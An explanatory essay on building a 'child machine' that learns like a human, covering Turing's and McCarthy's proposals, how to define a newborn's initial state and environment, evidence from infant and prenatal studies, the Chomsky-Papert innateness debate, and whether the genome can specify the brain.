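# Reproducing a Human Learner in a Machine: Specifying the Initial State and the Environment

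## What does it mean to reproduce a human learner in a machine?

A newborn child can do very little, and it acquires most of its later abilities by growing up among other people. Since 1950, researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed making intelligent machines the same way, by building something that starts roughly where a child starts and raising it so that it develops adult abilities. They have called such a machine a child machine, a baby machine or a robot child. The idea is still current. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who called a machine that grows into intelligence the way a person does "the oldest dream" in the field.

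The proposal relies on descriptions of what a child starts with and what surrounds it while it grows. How complete they have to be depends on what "reproducing" means, and researchers have meant quite different things by it.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. From his own rate of about a thousand digits of programme a day, he estimated that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program such a machine by hand, if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a faster method, so he considered what produces an adult mind and named three components: its initial state, "say at birth"; the education it receives; and its other experience. A programmer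 could then write only the child's mind and leave the rest to teaching.

Programming a child's mind and then educating it saves work only if a child's mind is much simpler than an adult's. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", where mechanism means roughly what is already written in it. He hoped this was true but gave no evidence. If the newborn brain holds a great deal of mechanism, the programmer would still have to write much of the mind by hand. Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

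Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can choose a change that might cure it. With this method, nobody can assess the child programme on its own, because a machine that learns badly may have a bad design or a bad teacher.

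Turing described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. A pupil taught only this way can receive roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments the teacher applies, so Turing added "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He was undecided about how much to build in. The machine could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference and a store full of definitions and propositions. Given the proposition "Everything that teacher says is true" and an order to do its homework, the second kind of machine would start the homework.

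Turing had tried a version of this before. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, he suggested that the infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", one whose parts are put together largely at random, and that training can organise it. According to Proudfoot's *Child machines*, he tried to train one kind of unorganised machine with "pleasure" and "pain" inputs, but was disappointed by how slowly it learned. Copeland and Proudfoot identify an unorganised machine of this sort as the child machine he mentioned teaching in 1950.

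### McCarthy's well-designed child

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that a child's mind is far from blank at birth and that this is a good thing. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that what a child learns about the world rests on innate mental structure that goes well beyond the universal grammar some linguists believe in. The world has its own structure, in which objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them and usually move continuously from one place to another. Evolution has very likely produced children who interpret what they see in terms of such objects. McCarthy proposed to ask, as a designer would, which structures would be useful to a robot, and then to look for experiments that could show whether people and animals are born with them.

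In slides for a talk under the same title, McCarthy (2007) called the position he opposed the "Lockean baby", after the philosopher John Locke, who held that the mind begins as a blank slate and builds its knowledge by associating sensations. McCarthy bet that getting from a blank slate to the existence of three-dimensional objects would take a long time, and he did not think that any AI system had done it. In the article itself, as Sparks (2001) quotes it in a course discussion, McCarthy blamed the failure of earlier artificial babies on this kind of starting point. He reasoned that the main features of the world have been there for several billion years, so each animal should not have to learn them afresh. That is a reason to expect innate knowledge to be useful, but it does not establish that a machine without it must fail, and the only evidence McCarthy had was the failures up to his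 own time.

His list of what a robot child should have includes:

- a distinction between how things look and how they are
- three-dimensional objects that last, move continuously and have parts
- natural kinds, such as lemons, whose members share properties that the child has yet to discover
- an understanding that actions have effects, and an ability to work backwards from a goal to the steps that lead to it
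- curiosity with a focus, and some ability to introspect

McCarthy cited an experiment as evidence that real babies start with something of the sort. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated it in 1993 with two-month-olds. The babies watched one object pass behind a screen and another come out on the far side, at about the moment it would have if the first had hit it. Once the babies were bored with this, the experimenters removed the screen and showed them either the first object hitting the second and setting it moving, or the first stopping short and the second moving anyway. The babies looked longer when the first object stopped short. A control group that had not seen the screened version looked equally long at both events. McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. But two-month-olds have already spent two months looking at things, so the experiment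 shows that the expectation comes early and does not rule out some learning.

McCarthy challenged engineers to build a robot baby that passes the experiment "honestly". It could start out knowing about collisions and about hidden objects, but it should not start with knowledge that combines the two. He said he had no design, only "some ideas". The robot would mostly have the abilities that real children seem to have, "but sometimes we can do better", so it would not be an exact copy of a child.

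### Learner, initial state, environment, outcome

Turing and McCarthy disagree about how much a child starts with, so their positions are easier to compare in terms that do not assume an answer.

A *learner* is a system whose later behaviour depends on its initial state and on what happens to it. A machine can be a learner in this sense, just as a child is.

The *initial state* is everything about the learner that is fixed at the chosen starting moment. It includes the body, the brain's wiring, the learning rules, the drives (innate signals, such as hunger, that make some states rewarding or aversive) and any programme for later growth, such as puberty. This is wider than Turing's "mechanism". Unlike a notebook, a newborn has a rule for what gets written in it, and that rule is part of the initial state however blank the pages are. The choice of starting moment matters because everything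 that affects the learner afterwards counts as environment.

The *environment* is whatever determines what the learner senses next, given all it has sensed and done so far. Write *o*ₜ for what the learner senses at step *t* and *a*ₜ for what it does. The environment then fixes the probabilities

P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Turing's education and his "other experience" both fall under this heading. Two babies in the same household can have different experiences of the same environment, because a baby who cries gets picked up and one who sleeps does not. A description of the environment therefore has to cover how the household would respond to whatever the baby might do, not just what happened to one baby.

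The *outcome* is the abilities and behaviour by which we judge the learner, together with the ages at which they appear. We include the ages because two learners can become equally fluent after very different amounts of time and exposure.

### The same division in symbols

In March 2026 the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik put a similar division into equations. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, split the learner into a System A, which learns by observing, a System B, which learns by acting, and a System M, which controls when each of them learns and from what. Inherited parameters, written φ (phi), set all of this up:

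A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The first line produces a learner, and the second changes it one step at a time for as long as it lives. The example of a baby learning to eat with a spoon can illustrate every symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning | The baby and the spoon |
|---|---|---|
| φ | The information that the learner inherits | The genes she got from her parents |
| Init | The procedure that turns φ into a first state | The growth that turns those genes into a newborn with eyes, hands and a brain |
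| A₀, then A₁, A₂, … | What the learner has picked up by observing, at each step | Her idea of what happens to porridge when a spoon tips |
| B₀, then B₁, B₂, … | What the learner has picked up by acting, at each step | Her control over the arm that holds the spoon |
| M | The fixed controller of learning | Whatever makes her watch her father eat at one moment and grab the spoon at the next |
| Env | The surroundings that respond to the learner | The porridge, gravity, and the father who takes the spoon away when she throws it |
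| Update | The change that one step of experience makes | After a spill she holds the spoon a little flatter |

M has no subscript because it stays the same for life. Dupoux and colleagues concede that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school. They argue, however, that a fixed controller can still support learning from what others communicate and from imagination.

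They propose to search for φ with an outer loop rather than read it off a human being. The loop would simulate a whole life, score it with a fitness function, adjust φ and start again. This follows Turing's comparison with evolution, except that an optimisation procedure replaces his experimenter. People would write only the fitness function and the environments. The search would take a lot of computation, because each life gives the outer loop a single data point and millions of lives would be needed. A φ that scores well also might not resemble what a human baby inherits.

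The equations have no symbol for the body, although M receives signals from it, such as pain and energy level. Using the notation for a human child therefore requires adding the body to what Init produces. The notation also doesn't describe a working system. Dupoux and colleagues call their architecture a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

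### Three goals under one phrase

"Reproducing a human learner" can refer to at least three projects, which differ in what a researcher must specify before starting. It is an open question which of them are feasible.

To copy one particular child, the builder needs that child's own initial state and environment, and the outcome is the person the child becomes. Turing pointed out that for a machine with a finite set of distinct states, such as a digital computer, the initial state and the inputs together fix every later state, and reasonably accurate knowledge now gives reasonably accurate knowledge later. He did not think the nervous system was such a machine. In the physical universe, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. So whoever wants to copy a child also has to state a tolerance, which is how large an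 error in the starting state or the surroundings can be before a different person results. Small errors can also compound. If the copy cries a minute later than the original did, someone else may come to pick it up, and from then on the two have different histories.

Turing thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from a single cell of a man's skin. He would have given this feat the very highest praise, but would not have called it constructing a thinking machine. The biologist, like ordinary parents, does not have to know what the initial state contains, because the cell carries it. The builder of a machine has no such cell and must write down whatever the cell would have supplied.

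**Producing a typical human learner** doesn't require matching any particular individual. The starting state has to fall within the human range, the environment has to be one in which children ordinarily grow up, and the abilities that normally follow have to appear at roughly the normal ages. How the learner acquires those abilities also matters. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that holding a conversation is too weak a requirement for intelligence like ours, and that the machine should be able to learn to hold one in any natural language from the data available to any child who grows up around that language. This rules out an initial state with English built in, since the same newborn would have learned Finnish in a Finnish family.

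Proudfoot reports a related distinction from Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague and later a builder of learning machines, who wanted a "human-type" machine as well as a "human-level" one. He considered HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, only human-level. It is much less clear which human features make a machine human-type. The builders of Diego-san, a robot toddler, gave it a body that moves as a whole, as a human body does, because they believe this affects how intelligence develops. If they are right, the specification of a typical learner should describe the body in some detail, much of which could otherwise be left out.

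**Matching a child's abilities by any means.** The builder specifies only the abilities, and may choose any φ and Env that produce them and ignore the ages at which children acquire them. McCarthy's robot child leans this way, since it may improve on a real child. Dupoux and colleagues also take inspiration from natural intelligence without committing to replicate it. Although Turing wrote about children, his goal was similar. He wanted a machine that played the imitation game well, and he was willing to do without legs and perhaps eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed him that two-way communication between teacher and pupil is enough.

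A machine can do well by this standard even if we learn little about children from it. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a system that succeeded on 98 percent of a series of tasks modelled on infant development. A group at MIT built it for a government competition in infant-like common sense, combining a neural network with a statistical method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The score measures the system's answers, and a system could give the same answers without having learned them as an infant does. McCarthy recognised this problem in his memo *Locke* (1979), where he imagined a program that learned what a human knows without any innate ideas. He wrote that such a program would vindicate Locke but leave open whether it approximated human behaviour. Failing to find one would prove less, since somebody cleverer might still succeed.

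Some tests of success require more than matching a typical learner's abilities but less than producing such a learner. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting the hours of exposure a machine needs to learn a language about as well as a child. A machine that needed the same number of hours as a child would meet a constraint on how it learns, but its initial state could still be nothing like a baby's.

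## What belongs to the initial state, and when does it begin?

A newborn has been growing for about nine months and has been able to hear for roughly the last three. Whether this history belongs to her initial state or to her environment depends on *time zero*, the moment when the description of the learner starts.

Turing suggested starting at birth, but the definition of the initial state doesn't require this. One could also start at conception, or when the fetus begins to hear.

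| Time zero | Initial state | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The fertilised egg, with its genes and its other contents | The womb, including the mother's hormones, diet and voice, then everything after birth |
| Onset of hearing | A fetus with working ears, a partly built brain and a programme for the rest of its growth | The sounds that reach the womb and the other conditions of late pregnancy, then everything after birth |
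| Birth | The newborn, including whatever she learned in the womb | Everything after birth |

A later time zero shortens the description of the environment and lengthens the description of the learner. The fertilised egg is a single cell, though its genes may not describe it completely, but anyone who starts there must also describe a pregnancy in enough detail for the egg to develop into a baby. Starting at birth removes the need to describe the pregnancy, but it requires a description of a brain with tens of billions of neurons, and nobody knows how to obtain one from a real brain.

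Birth is also a poor marker of how far a baby has developed. A baby born ten weeks early hears voices in an incubator at an age when most babies still hear them through their mothers' bodies.

### What newborns have already heard

In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer tested whether newborns recognise their mothers' voices. Newborns suck in bursts and can change how long they pause between them. DeCasper and Fifer gave ten babies, all under three days old, a dummy that controlled a tape recording, and measured each baby's usual pause. For half of the babies, a longer pause than usual then played their own mother's voice reading a story, and a shorter one played another woman's voice. The other half had the opposite rule. Eight of the ten babies shifted their pauses in the direction that played their mother's voice.

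These babies had spent at most twelve hours with their mothers since birth, but that may be enough time to learn a voice. To address this possibility, DeCasper and Melanie Spence, in a 1986 study, asked pregnant women to recite one passage from a children's story every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, sixteen of the babies could choose, again by sucking, between that passage and a new one. They favoured the familiar passage, even when the recording was of another baby's mother. Twelve newborns whose mothers had not recited it showed no preference. The samples are small, but it is hard to see where the babies could have learned the passage except in the womb.

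If time zero is birth, a newborn's preference for a particular story is part of the initial state even though the baby learned it. So "part of the initial state" cannot mean the same as "innate". In the first equation of Dupoux and colleagues, A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ), the newborn's state depends only on inherited information. But these newborns' preferences also depended on what their mothers had read aloud, so either Init needs the prenatal environment as a second input or time zero must be set before hearing begins.

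Prenatal hearing also partly fits a newborn's initial state to her household, because the voice she prefers usually belongs to the person who will talk to her. Combining one newborn's initial state with another's household would lose this fit. The mismatch is probably minor for a typical learner, since babies adopted at birth still learn to talk, but it would make a copy of one particular child inaccurate from the first day.

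### Activity in the retina before sight

The visual system is active in the womb, where there is very little to see. Before the eyes receive any images, cells in the retina fire spontaneously, in bursts that spread across it as waves. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments and models suggesting that these *retinal waves* guide the growth of maps in the brain, so that nerve fibres from the retina reach the right targets before the animal has seen anything. The waves may also prepare the animal for specific kinds of visual input. In mice, according to *ReWaRD* (Cappell, Stoll and colleagues, 2023), some waves travel in a consistent direction and resemble the flow of images that a moving animal will see later.

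If the waves work as training data, a network with no visual organisation should acquire some by training on them. Earlier studies mostly used convolutional networks, which have a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels and respond to edges even before training, so they are poorly suited to showing where that organisation comes from. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used transformers, which lack this preference. They generated up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves, with settings derived from recordings in chicks, and trained networks with 23 to 36 million adjustable parameters. The training rule made a network respond more similarly to frames from the same 300 milliseconds and less similarly to frames from different moments.

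Pandey and colleagues then looked for three features that they attribute to newborn visual systems. In tests with lines at ten orientations, the early layers of the trained networks responded similarly to similar angles. The researchers also presented sixteen objects that combined four shapes with four colours. The untrained networks grouped these by colour and the trained ones by shape, most clearly in the later layers. The area of the image that influences a unit also grew from layer to layer. All three features became stronger with more waves, and none appeared when the networks received the same frames in a random order.

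Pandey and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in guiding this organisation if adapting to the waves is enough to produce it. The researchers supplied both the wave generator and the training rule, which favours whatever stays similar over 300 milliseconds. An animal has to grow both a retina that fires in waves and connections that learn from them, and genes are the obvious candidate for directing that growth. The experiment also shows only that visual organisation could arise this way, not how much of it does in a brain.

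How to classify the waves depends on when time zero is set and what counts as the learner. If time zero is birth, the waves are already over, and the wiring they leave behind is part of the initial state. If time zero is earlier, the waves belong to the learner's programme of growth as long as the learner includes the body, since the learner's own eye produces them. They are environment only if the learner is taken to be the brain without the eye. Pandey and colleagues write of a "prenatal visual world", which suggests they are treating the waves as environment.

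A builder might be able to start before birth and write down a wave generator and a learning rule. Together these are far shorter than a description of the wiring of a newborn's visual system, which nobody has. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues found that networks pretrained on waves better separated their responses to different objects, so the early training can help with recognising things later.

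### An inventory of the newborn

If birth is time zero, the initial state includes at least the newborn's body and senses, wiring, learning rules, drives, the reflexes that select what she takes in, any prior content, and a timetable for the rest of her growth. These overlap, but each covers something the others don't.

The body determines what the baby can sense and do. A humanoid robot or animated figure has roughly 200 to 300 independent ways of moving, which is a lot to explore by trial and error. Dupoux and colleagues report the idea that a newborn's task is easier because her muscles tend to work together in groups, which leaves her fewer separate movements to try. Without a description of the body, we could not tell what the baby would experience in a given household, because what she sees in a room depends on things like whether she can lift her head.

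Wiring is the pattern of connections among the learner's neurons at birth. If the description of the initial state omits it, we do not know what she still has to discover. For example, a learner that receives the points of an image as a jumbled list must first work out which ones are neighbours, unlike one whose eye connects to its brain in an orderly map that already places neighbouring points next to each other.

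Learning rules determine how experience changes the wiring. When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the frames, the same kind of network failed to learn from the same pictures. The order mattered because the network's learning rule compares frames that are close in time; shuffling would not have affected a rule that processed each frame separately. Without the learning rules, a description of the newborn covers only one instant and can't be used to predict how she will differ an hour later.

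Describing the drives takes more than listing names such as hunger and thirst. In Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*, the record of a 1975 debate at Royaumont between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Norbert Bischof divides a drive into a search, which comes with tension, and an act such as eating, which releases the tension and feels pleasant. Both are distinct from the biological benefit. A hungry animal looks for the experience of eating, and nourishment usually follows. The description therefore has to state which signals end the search, because a learner that sought nourishment directly would behave differently from one that sought a full stomach. Without any drives, the learner can form expectations about the world but has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Whether human drives would give a machine human motives is a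 separate question.

Newborns attend to some things more than others. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues reported that babies in their first hour followed a face-like pattern with their eyes and heads further than a pattern with the same features scrambled. Newborns also listen longer to speech than to many other sounds. A reflex like this teaches the baby nothing by itself, but it changes what she learns from. If she looks at faces slightly more than chance, she will have seen many more of them by six months. Someone who omitted the reflex from the initial state and then noticed how good she was with faces might credit her with knowledge of faces, or with a special rule for learning them.

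Prior content is whatever the newborn already takes for granted, such as McCarthy's lasting objects. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it real babies have, but the psychologist Susan Carey argues on general grounds that they must have some. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey (2011) argues that learning is a computation on representations, so the first episode of learning needs representations that no earlier learning produced. These might be very simple, and the argument does not establish what they are. A description of the initial state without prior content would therefore lack the terms in which the learner records her first experience.

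It is easy to count prior content twice, once as knowledge and once as a learning mechanism. The psychologist Karmiloff-Smith and her co-authors distinguished innate knowledge from innate learning mechanisms, and both from constraints on timing. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that knowledge and mechanisms lie on a continuum. The example of lasting objects supports him. A learner might start with connections that represent such objects, or it might learn about them quickly because its learning rule detects whatever stays the same from one moment to the next. An observer who tested the learner a few weeks later could have trouble telling which.

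The timetable for later changes includes *critical periods*, stretches of development in which some kind of experience has a large and lasting effect that it would not have at other times. An editor's note to Chomsky's *Initial States and Steady States* (1980) describes kittens raised from birth in tall cylinders painted with only vertical or only horizontal stripes. Very young kittens have neurons for both, but in these kittens only the neurons that matched the painted stripes stayed active, and the loss of the others could be permanent. Human infants lose abilities too, though less drastically. At six months they can tell individual monkeys apart by their faces as well as individual people, but by nine months, as Dupoux and colleagues recount, they have largely lost this ability with monkeys. Between six and twelve months they also get better at the sounds of their own language and worse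 at those of others.

Eyesight also follows the timetable. Babies' vision starts out blurred and sharpens over months. Dupoux and colleagues mention the view that this helps, because a baby who cannot yet see detail has less to sort out. A machine with a sharp camera from its first day would skip that stage. It is unclear whether this matters, and researchers can't study the question using a description that has no timetable. Such a description would also imply that an experience has the same effect at any age and that the learner keeps a newborn's eyes and muscles for life.

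### Chomsky's initial state

Chomsky and his opponents at Royaumont disagreed about whether we could use this inventory, if it were complete, to look up what is innate.

Chomsky defined an initial state, S₀, as the state of the learner before any experience, and he treated it as the same for the whole species. In language, a person passes through a series of states and reaches a steady state, Sₛ, by about puberty, after which little changes except for details such as new words. If E is the experience along the way, then

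Sₛ = S₀(E).

S₀ here is a function that takes in experience and produces an adult's knowledge of the language, so a theory of S₀ is a theory of how people learn language. Chomsky expected other abilities, such as recognising faces, to have quite different functions. He saw no more reason to expect a general theory of learning than a general theory of how organs grow.

The initial state, S₀, comes before experience by definition, so for speech it must come before hearing begins. The newborns in DeCasper's experiments were already past it because they had heard speech in the womb.

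To find out what S₀ contains, Chomsky looked for things that adults know but could hardly have learned from experience. In his simplest example, we turn "The man is tall" into the question "Is the man tall?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences could infer either that the first "is" in the sentence moves or that the "is" after the subject moves. For "The man who is tall is sad", the first rule produces "Is the man who tall is sad?" and the second produces the correct "Is the man who is tall sad?" According to Chomsky, children never make the mistake that the first rule would produce, even though finding the first "is" requires knowing only the order of the words, and a person might never encounter a sentence that shows which rule is right. He concluded that S₀ makes the child consider only rules that depend on the structure of the sentence.

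The argument relies on a claim about what children hear, which Chomsky did not check. He said that a complete record of one person's experience would test it, but that compiling one would be "totally boring". Later researchers tried to show that a learner without this restriction could learn the right rule from ordinary speech. Piattelli Palmarini (2019), in *Reflections on Piaget*, finds their attempts unpersuasive, but he organised the debate and sides with Chomsky.

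David Premack, who taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to use plastic tokens as words, raised a different difficulty. Sarah had learned to add a plural token in sentences such as "apple banana is red". She could have learned to add it whenever two words came before "is", or whenever the subject was plural. When Premack tested her with "red apple" and "orange grape", she used the plural only for the second, which names two fruits. So a chimpanzee also passed over the rule of counting words. Sarah was only one animal, and she may have just noticed whether there were two things or one. But the result weakens the argument that learners who prefer abstract rules do so because of a mechanism that exists only for human language.

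### Papert's perceptron

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, doubted that the question of what is innate was clear enough to answer. He made the point in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* (Papert, 1980) with a perceptron, a simple learning machine whose initial state we can know completely.

A perceptron has a retina, on which the experimenter projects a black figure on a white ground. Many small mechanisms each apply a yes-or-no test to only one tiny region of the picture, producing 1 for yes or 0 for no. A central unit multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. When the experimenter signals that the output was wrong, the machine adjusts its weights.

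Papert pointed out that a theorem by Leonhard Euler gives such a machine a way to learn whether a picture contains fewer than, say, three separate blobs. The task looks impossible because a blob can be any size and no mechanism can follow it from one end to the other. The method treats each black pixel as a small square. It counts the corners, edges and faces of the squares, counting a shared corner or edge only once, and then computes corners minus edges plus faces.

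| Picture | Corners | Edges | Faces | Corners − edges + faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two pixels side by side | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate pixels | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring of eight pixels round a hole | 16 | 24 | 8 | 0 |

Each part of this sum depends on at most a two-by-two patch of pixels. A face is present if its pixel is black, an edge if either of the two pixels beside it is black, and a corner if any of the four pixels around it is black. With a weight of +1 for corners and faces and −1 for edges, the central unit gets 1 for a single blob and 2 for two blobs, so the question can be answered with a threshold between 2 and 3. The machine does not need to start with these weights. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, an early paper on perceptrons, notes that a perceptron can learn any discrimination for which suitable weights exist.

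The ring shows a limit that Papert's account at Royaumont leaves out. The sum equals the number of blobs minus the number of holes, so it counts blobs only in pictures without holes. A ring and a separate pixel together give 1, the same as a single pixel alone. No choice of weights fixes this in general. Papert knew this, because he and Marvin Minsky had proved it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, states the theorem as "Bounded-order perceptrons cannot detect connectedness". Bounded order means that each local mechanism examines at most a fixed number of pixels, however large the picture.

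Papert then imagined an investigator who has the full wiring diagram, has never heard of Euler's theorem, and wants to know whether the machine has an innate sense of the number of blobs. The investigator would find nothing in the diagram that looks like number and might decide that part of the diagram was missing. Papert concluded that even someone who knows both the diagram and the theorem cannot simply answer yes or no, because the machine's sense of number is innate under some meanings of the word but not others.

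I think the limit on holes makes his case stronger. The wiring lets the machine compute the number of blobs minus the number of holes. This is the same as counting blobs only if the machine is never shown a picture with a hole in it. That depends on its environment, so even a complete description of the initial state would not include it.

For human beings, Papert recommended looking for precursors. He took from Piaget the principle that everything in an adult's mind develops out of earlier things that may not resemble it. On this view, we find what is innate by tracing each adult concept back, step by step, to something a newborn has, rather than by looking for innate concepts in a list of adult ones.

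### The nativists' answer

Chomsky replied that Papert hoped children learn grammar from more general precursors but had not proposed a mechanism, so the idea was not clear enough to refute. If someone specified a general way of learning precisely enough, one could work out whether it leads to human grammar. Chomsky gave the example of Patrick Suppes, whose statistical model of learning was explicit enough for Suppes to prove that it would learn a kind of grammar too weak for any human language. Chomsky thought it a merit in a theory to be clear enough to refute, a standard that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had also met.

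In a later *Discussion* (Papert, 1980), Papert suggested that a rule about the subject of a sentence might come more easily to babies than a rule about the first "is", because they organise their own behaviour in terms of a subject and an action. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this confuses two meanings of "subject". When a child says "Give the apple to me", the subject of the sentence is the person she is speaking to, not the child herself.

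Chomsky also observed that proposing a general learning mechanism is itself making a claim about S₀. In the inventory's terms, he and Papert agreed that the initial state must account for what children learn, but disagreed about how much prior content explains and how much learning rules do.

Fodor argued, more radically, that a learner who tests a hypothesis against experience must already be able to represent it. A theory of learning, in his words, is about "how the environment selects among the innately specified concepts", and cannot explain where the concepts come from. Applied to the perceptron, this means that the wiring fixes every discrimination that some set of weights could produce, and training only selects among them. "Fewer than three blobs" is one of these discriminations, as long as there are no holes. *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014), a post on a linguistics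 blog that collects Fodor's statements from the debate, calls the argument close to a tautology, but notes that it allows for new concepts that arrive by maturation, which would put them in the timetable.

"Innate" is now too broad, because it covers everything a learner could ever come to think. A reader of the post gave the example of smartphones. Louis XIV was presumably born able to acquire the concept of a smartphone, but it would be odd to say that he had the concept. Fodor later argued that people acquire concepts through purely biological processes, so concepts need be neither learned nor innate. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, defend the ordinary view that people can learn them. This disagreement is not about any fact about the perceptron that is missing from the wiring diagram.

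A builder can therefore copy a perceptron without deciding whether its sense of number is innate, but simplifying it is riskier. If the builder sees nothing numerical about the corner detectors and leaves them out, the simpler machine may seem to work, because the number of edges minus three times the number of faces is still 1 for a single pixel (4 − 3) and for two pixels side by side (7 − 6). But for a solid two-by-two block of pixels, which has 12 edges and 4 faces, it gives 0 instead of 1.

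## Is the genome a complete description of the initial state?

Papert's investigator had the perceptron's complete wiring diagram. Nobody has one for a newborn, but anyone can download a human genome, which fits on a memory stick. If the genome fully specified a baby's state at birth, a builder could use it as φ, Dupoux and colleagues' symbol for inherited information, and would then only have to describe the environment.

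### How much a genome can hold

DNA is a string of four kinds of base, so each position holds two bits. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium gives a length of 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. At about 3.1 billion base pairs, a genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A baby has two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

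Most of the genome probably has no function. Geneticists estimate the functional share by looking for *constraint*, which means that fewer changes have survived at a position than expected by chance, presumably because the changes harmed their carriers. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports constraint at 7.1 percent of bases in a comparison of 240 mammals. Comparisons this broad miss sequences that matter only in some species. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, also compared more closely related pairs of species and estimated 8.2 percent. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) estimates that mutations can do harm at 9.0 to 9.2 percent of the bases that do not code for proteins.

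These methods may still miss some functional DNA. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a 2026 study of worms, suggests that changing the length of a stretch of DNA can be harmful even where changing a single base is not, because the distance between two regulatory sequences matters. More of the genome would then be functional, but this would add little information, since a length takes only a few bits to specify.

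An adult brain, by comparison, has about 86 billion neurons and something like 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection goes means picking one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes log₂(86 billion) ≈ 36 bits.

| Description | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3.1 billion bases × 2 bits | 775 megabytes |
| Constrained part of the genome | roughly 7 to 10 percent of the above | 55 to 75 megabytes |
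| List of the brain's connections | 10¹⁴ connections × 36 bits | 450 terabytes |

The list is about 580,000 times as long as the genome, and it leaves out the strengths of the connections. But it describes an adult, and many connections form only after birth. If a newborn had a tenth as many, its list would still be nearly 60,000 times as long as the genome.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador based an argument about innate ability on this comparison in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, but his own figures, 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits for the brain's connections and about a gigabyte for the genome, give a factor of slightly under half a million. The smaller factor still supports his conclusion that the human genome cannot list every connection and has to encode rules by which a brain grows. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could contain a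 complete table of which neurons connect to which, because the worm has only 302 neurons and the table needs about 90,000 yes-or-no entries.

### What the arithmetic does not show

There are at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion genomes of human length, and vastly more possible wiring diagrams, so almost all wiring diagrams have no genome that could specify them. Either a real brain's diagram is one of the rare ones that a short set of rules can generate, or experience and chance determine the details that the rules don't.

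We cannot tell from the count how much each of these contributes. A short rule can specify a very large number of connections. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a hundred billion neurons identically every time. *Lost in translation* uses similar numbers to argue that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, but that would follow only if the brain's wiring had no short description, which the size of a list cannot establish.

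For the same reason, the arithmetic does not show that little is innate. Zador describes an experiment with two species of deer mice that dig different kinds of burrow. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more drastic case, in which experimenters blocked all neural activity in developing fish. Once the activity returned, the fish could immediately swim and respond properly to what they saw. The circuits for these behaviors must have formed without any learning from neural activity.

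A large genome is also poor evidence that an animal knows a lot at birth. According to Zador, one lungfish species has a genome more than forty times as large as ours, but nobody concludes that it is born with proportionally more knowledge.

### A small network that generates a large one

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the *genomic bottleneck*, and he thinks it may be an advantage. He treats evolution as an outer loop around each individual's learning, much as Dupoux and colleagues propose. The information that evolution accumulates over generations has to fit in the genome, which is too small to record the details of every situation and so should favour wiring that is useful in many of them. Zador argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to this inheritance, and that it also lets them learn quickly. He concedes that humans spend unusually long learning.

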